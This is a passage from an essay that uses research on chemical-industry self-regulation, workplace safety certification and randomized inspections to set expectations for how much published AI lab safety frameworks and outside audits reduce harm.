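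The same reasoning suggests that an AI framework will have more effect on precautions that are cheap or that protect the company's interests, such as filters that stop a model from embarrassing its developer. Protection against government hackers is expensive, and in 2026 Anthropic changed its requirement for it into a recommendation to the whole industry.

### What outside auditors added

Critics had long complained that nobody checked what members of Responsible Care did. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about policies the plants were supposed to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and few of those answered every question. The association introduced voluntary reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated its survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

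From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by independent auditors, though a company could still avoid this by leaving. The auditors had to visit both a company's headquarters and its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. The new requirement gave researchers something like a natural experiment.

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at members' plants with those at other plants before and after the change. They used records from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and instrumental variables to account for selection. They detected no average effect from certification.

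Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Their sample contained 10,315 yearly records. If accidents were about as common as in the earlier study, the sample would include only about 130 accidents, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

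A draft of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), predicted that members would improve once auditors arrived. Two details in the draft probably explain why they didn't. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but they didn't require any particular level of pollution, so a plant with an excellent system could keep emitting as before.

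Government rules also came to cover more of the activities that Responsible Care asked for, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent in 2002. Once everyone has to do most of what a voluntary programme requires, membership makes less difference. Something similar may now be happening to AI safety frameworks in California, where large developers must publish one.

Another possibility, for accidents, is that the auditors who arrived in 2005 found few easy improvements left to make. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a 2014 draft of Li, Khanna and Vidovic's study, repeated the earlier analysis of membership for the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. Perhaps the programme helped only its first members, or perhaps non-members had copied them by then.

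### A safety standard that did both

The results for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, are more encouraging. Like Responsible Care, it required procedures rather than safety outcomes. To be certified, a site had to satisfy an outside certification body.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with government data on injuries at individual American workplaces. Sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites, so certification helped identify safer workplaces. They then matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and those serious enough to put a worker on different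 or restricted duties by 24 per cent, so the standard also seems to have changed how sites operated.

Suppose certified sites had 10 per cent fewer injuries than other sites before they applied, and certification then cut their injuries by a further 20 per cent. They would now have 28 per cent fewer injuries than other sites, and a customer choosing between suppliers would benefit from the whole difference. A government making the standard compulsory should expect a reduction of at most 20 per cent, because sites that didn't want the standard might improve less.

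The main weakness is timing. A site may apply for a certificate in the same year that it hires a better safety manager, and the manager might have reduced injuries without one. Matching sites on their past records doesn't solve this, because the decision to improve is new. Employers also keep the injury records themselves, so certification could change what they write down. We would have the same difficulties with a lab that publishes a framework in the year it decides to take safety more seriously.

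*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on the American stock market and also found that their safety performance improved after certification. The improvement was greater at companies with more complex and tightly linked operations. But these were listed companies that chose to get certified, so they too are a selected group.

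The studies of OHSAS 18001 and Responsible Care measured different things, which may explain why they found that OHSAS 18001 worked but detected no effect from Responsible Care certification, even though auditors looked at management systems in both. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the combined effect of adopting the standard and having it audited. The chemical companies had already had their programme for years, so those studies measured only the effect of adding auditors.

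### Inspections assigned at random

All of these studies depend on an assumption about why companies joined. Levine, Toffel and Johnson didn't need such an assumption in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012), because California's safety regulator chose some workplaces to inspect at random. They compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

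Random choice matters here because regulators usually inspect a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others, which makes inspections seem harmful. These workplaces also tend to improve afterwards even if the inspector does nothing, because a bad year is often partly bad luck and the next is usually more normal (regression to the mean). If an AI lab wrote a safety framework after an unusually bad year, the framework would likewise seem more effective than it was.

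Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected companies had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt sales, employment or company survival. Because inspections were assigned at random, the results can't be explained by careful employers choosing to be inspected, though some employers may simply have recorded fewer injuries after an inspector's visit.

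This result is a useful check on the others because a visit from an inspector who could impose fines reduced injuries by only 9 per cent. It would be surprising if a voluntary programme with no outside checks had reduced serious accidents by 69 per cent, as the larger estimate for Responsible Care implies. The comparison is rough, since membership lasts for years and an inspection is brief, and the two studies measured different kinds of harm. But the smaller estimate of about 30 per cent, though still large, seems easier to believe.

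### The conditions that seem to matter

King and Lenox concluded that programmes like Responsible Care probably need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Outsiders are needed because a trade association is reluctant to punish its own members and competition law limits how far it can. They must be informed because a company can otherwise join for the reputation and do nothing. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, lists similar features that successful programmes share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can negotiate new rules.

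The table sets the programmes beside each other.

| Programme | Who checks | Penalty | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the company itself | Expulsion, never used | Pollution no lower and perhaps higher, accidents probably lower |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors, who look at management systems | Expulsion | No further change that researchers could detect |
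| OHSAS 18001 | Outside auditors, who look at management systems | Loss of the certificate | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Random inspections in California | Government inspectors, who look at the workplace | Fines | 9% fewer injuries |

The table gives some support for outside checks, although Responsible Care's auditors are an exception. It also shows that a programme can have some effect with hardly any penalty. The case for measurable targets rests more on reasoning than on these estimates, because neither Responsible Care nor OHSAS 18001 required a particular result, and we don't know how much better they would have worked if they had.

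Supporters of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox explain that the institute had a powerful regulator behind it. It twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. This fits King and Lenox's theory well. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in their draft that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at about the same time, which leaves nobody to compare the members with. The institute is therefore one of the hardest examples of self-regulation to test, although it is the most admired, and the leading American AI labs are in much the same position.

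AI frameworks meet these conditions only in part. Outside audits are not yet standard, although Illinois will require them from 2028. Responsible Care's record suggests that the effect of audits will depend heavily on what the auditors examine. They may change very little if they only confirm that a lab has a procedure for testing models. They would learn whether the lab's precautions work by attacking its filters and trying to steal its model weights.

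The fines that the largest developers now face in California and Europe are stronger than anything Responsible Care had. But a penalty for breaking a promise has little force if the company can change the promise first. A lab in California can weaken its own framework, whereas a chemical company couldn't rewrite the association's codes by itself.

Compared with other industries, AI has outcomes that are easier to measure in one area and much harder to measure in other areas. Outsiders can test how easily a model gives dangerous help, but they have no similar test for how well a lab secures its weights or how it uses models internally.

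AI companies have a forum for discussing common rules, the Frontier Model Forum, and face a serious threat of stricter regulation. Fear of regulation can make companies form a programme without making the programme effective. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that after the chemical industry created its voluntary programme, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. Members got some of the protection they wanted even though their pollution didn't fall any faster. If frameworks reassure the public about AI companies in general, a careless lab will share the benefit.

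### How far the results carry over to AI

Even with all this data, the researchers often disagreed or found nothing definite. Li and colleagues couldn't detect an effect of certification in 10,315 yearly records. The twelve AI companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025 would take about 860 years to produce as many. The chemical studies could also compare members with hundreds of non-members, while the AI companies without a framework are few and mostly in other countries.

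Researchers also measured things that were unusually stable. King and Lenox restricted their study to 246 chemicals that plants had reported every year since 1987, and a pound of chlorine is as toxic now as it was then. AI models change within months, so a test or a count of incidents rarely measures the same thing from one year to the next.

These studies are therefore most useful for setting expectations before looking at AI companies. Where voluntary programmes worked at all, the more credible estimates are reductions of perhaps 20 or 30 per cent, and several programmes had no detectable benefit. In the example of the ten invented labs, those with frameworks had fewer than half as many incidents as the others. If frameworks have effects of the size found in other industries, selection probably explains most of a gap that large. These estimates are only a starting point, because an AI framework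 could work better or worse than a chemical industry code. For instance, there are fewer AI companies to coordinate, but they compete at a faster pace.

The results are least informative about catastrophes. The chemical industry created Responsible Care because of Bhopal, but researchers tested it on routine emissions and on accidents that killed or injured a few people. Disasters on the scale of Bhopal were too rare to study, so nobody knows whether the programme made another one less likely. Its effect on that risk could have been very different from its effect on everyday pollution and minor accidents. The chemical companies at least knew what a disaster would look like, since one had already happened. AI labs are writing rules for some events that have never happened, and their success in preventing ordinary misuse may be equally weak evidence that they can prevent those events.
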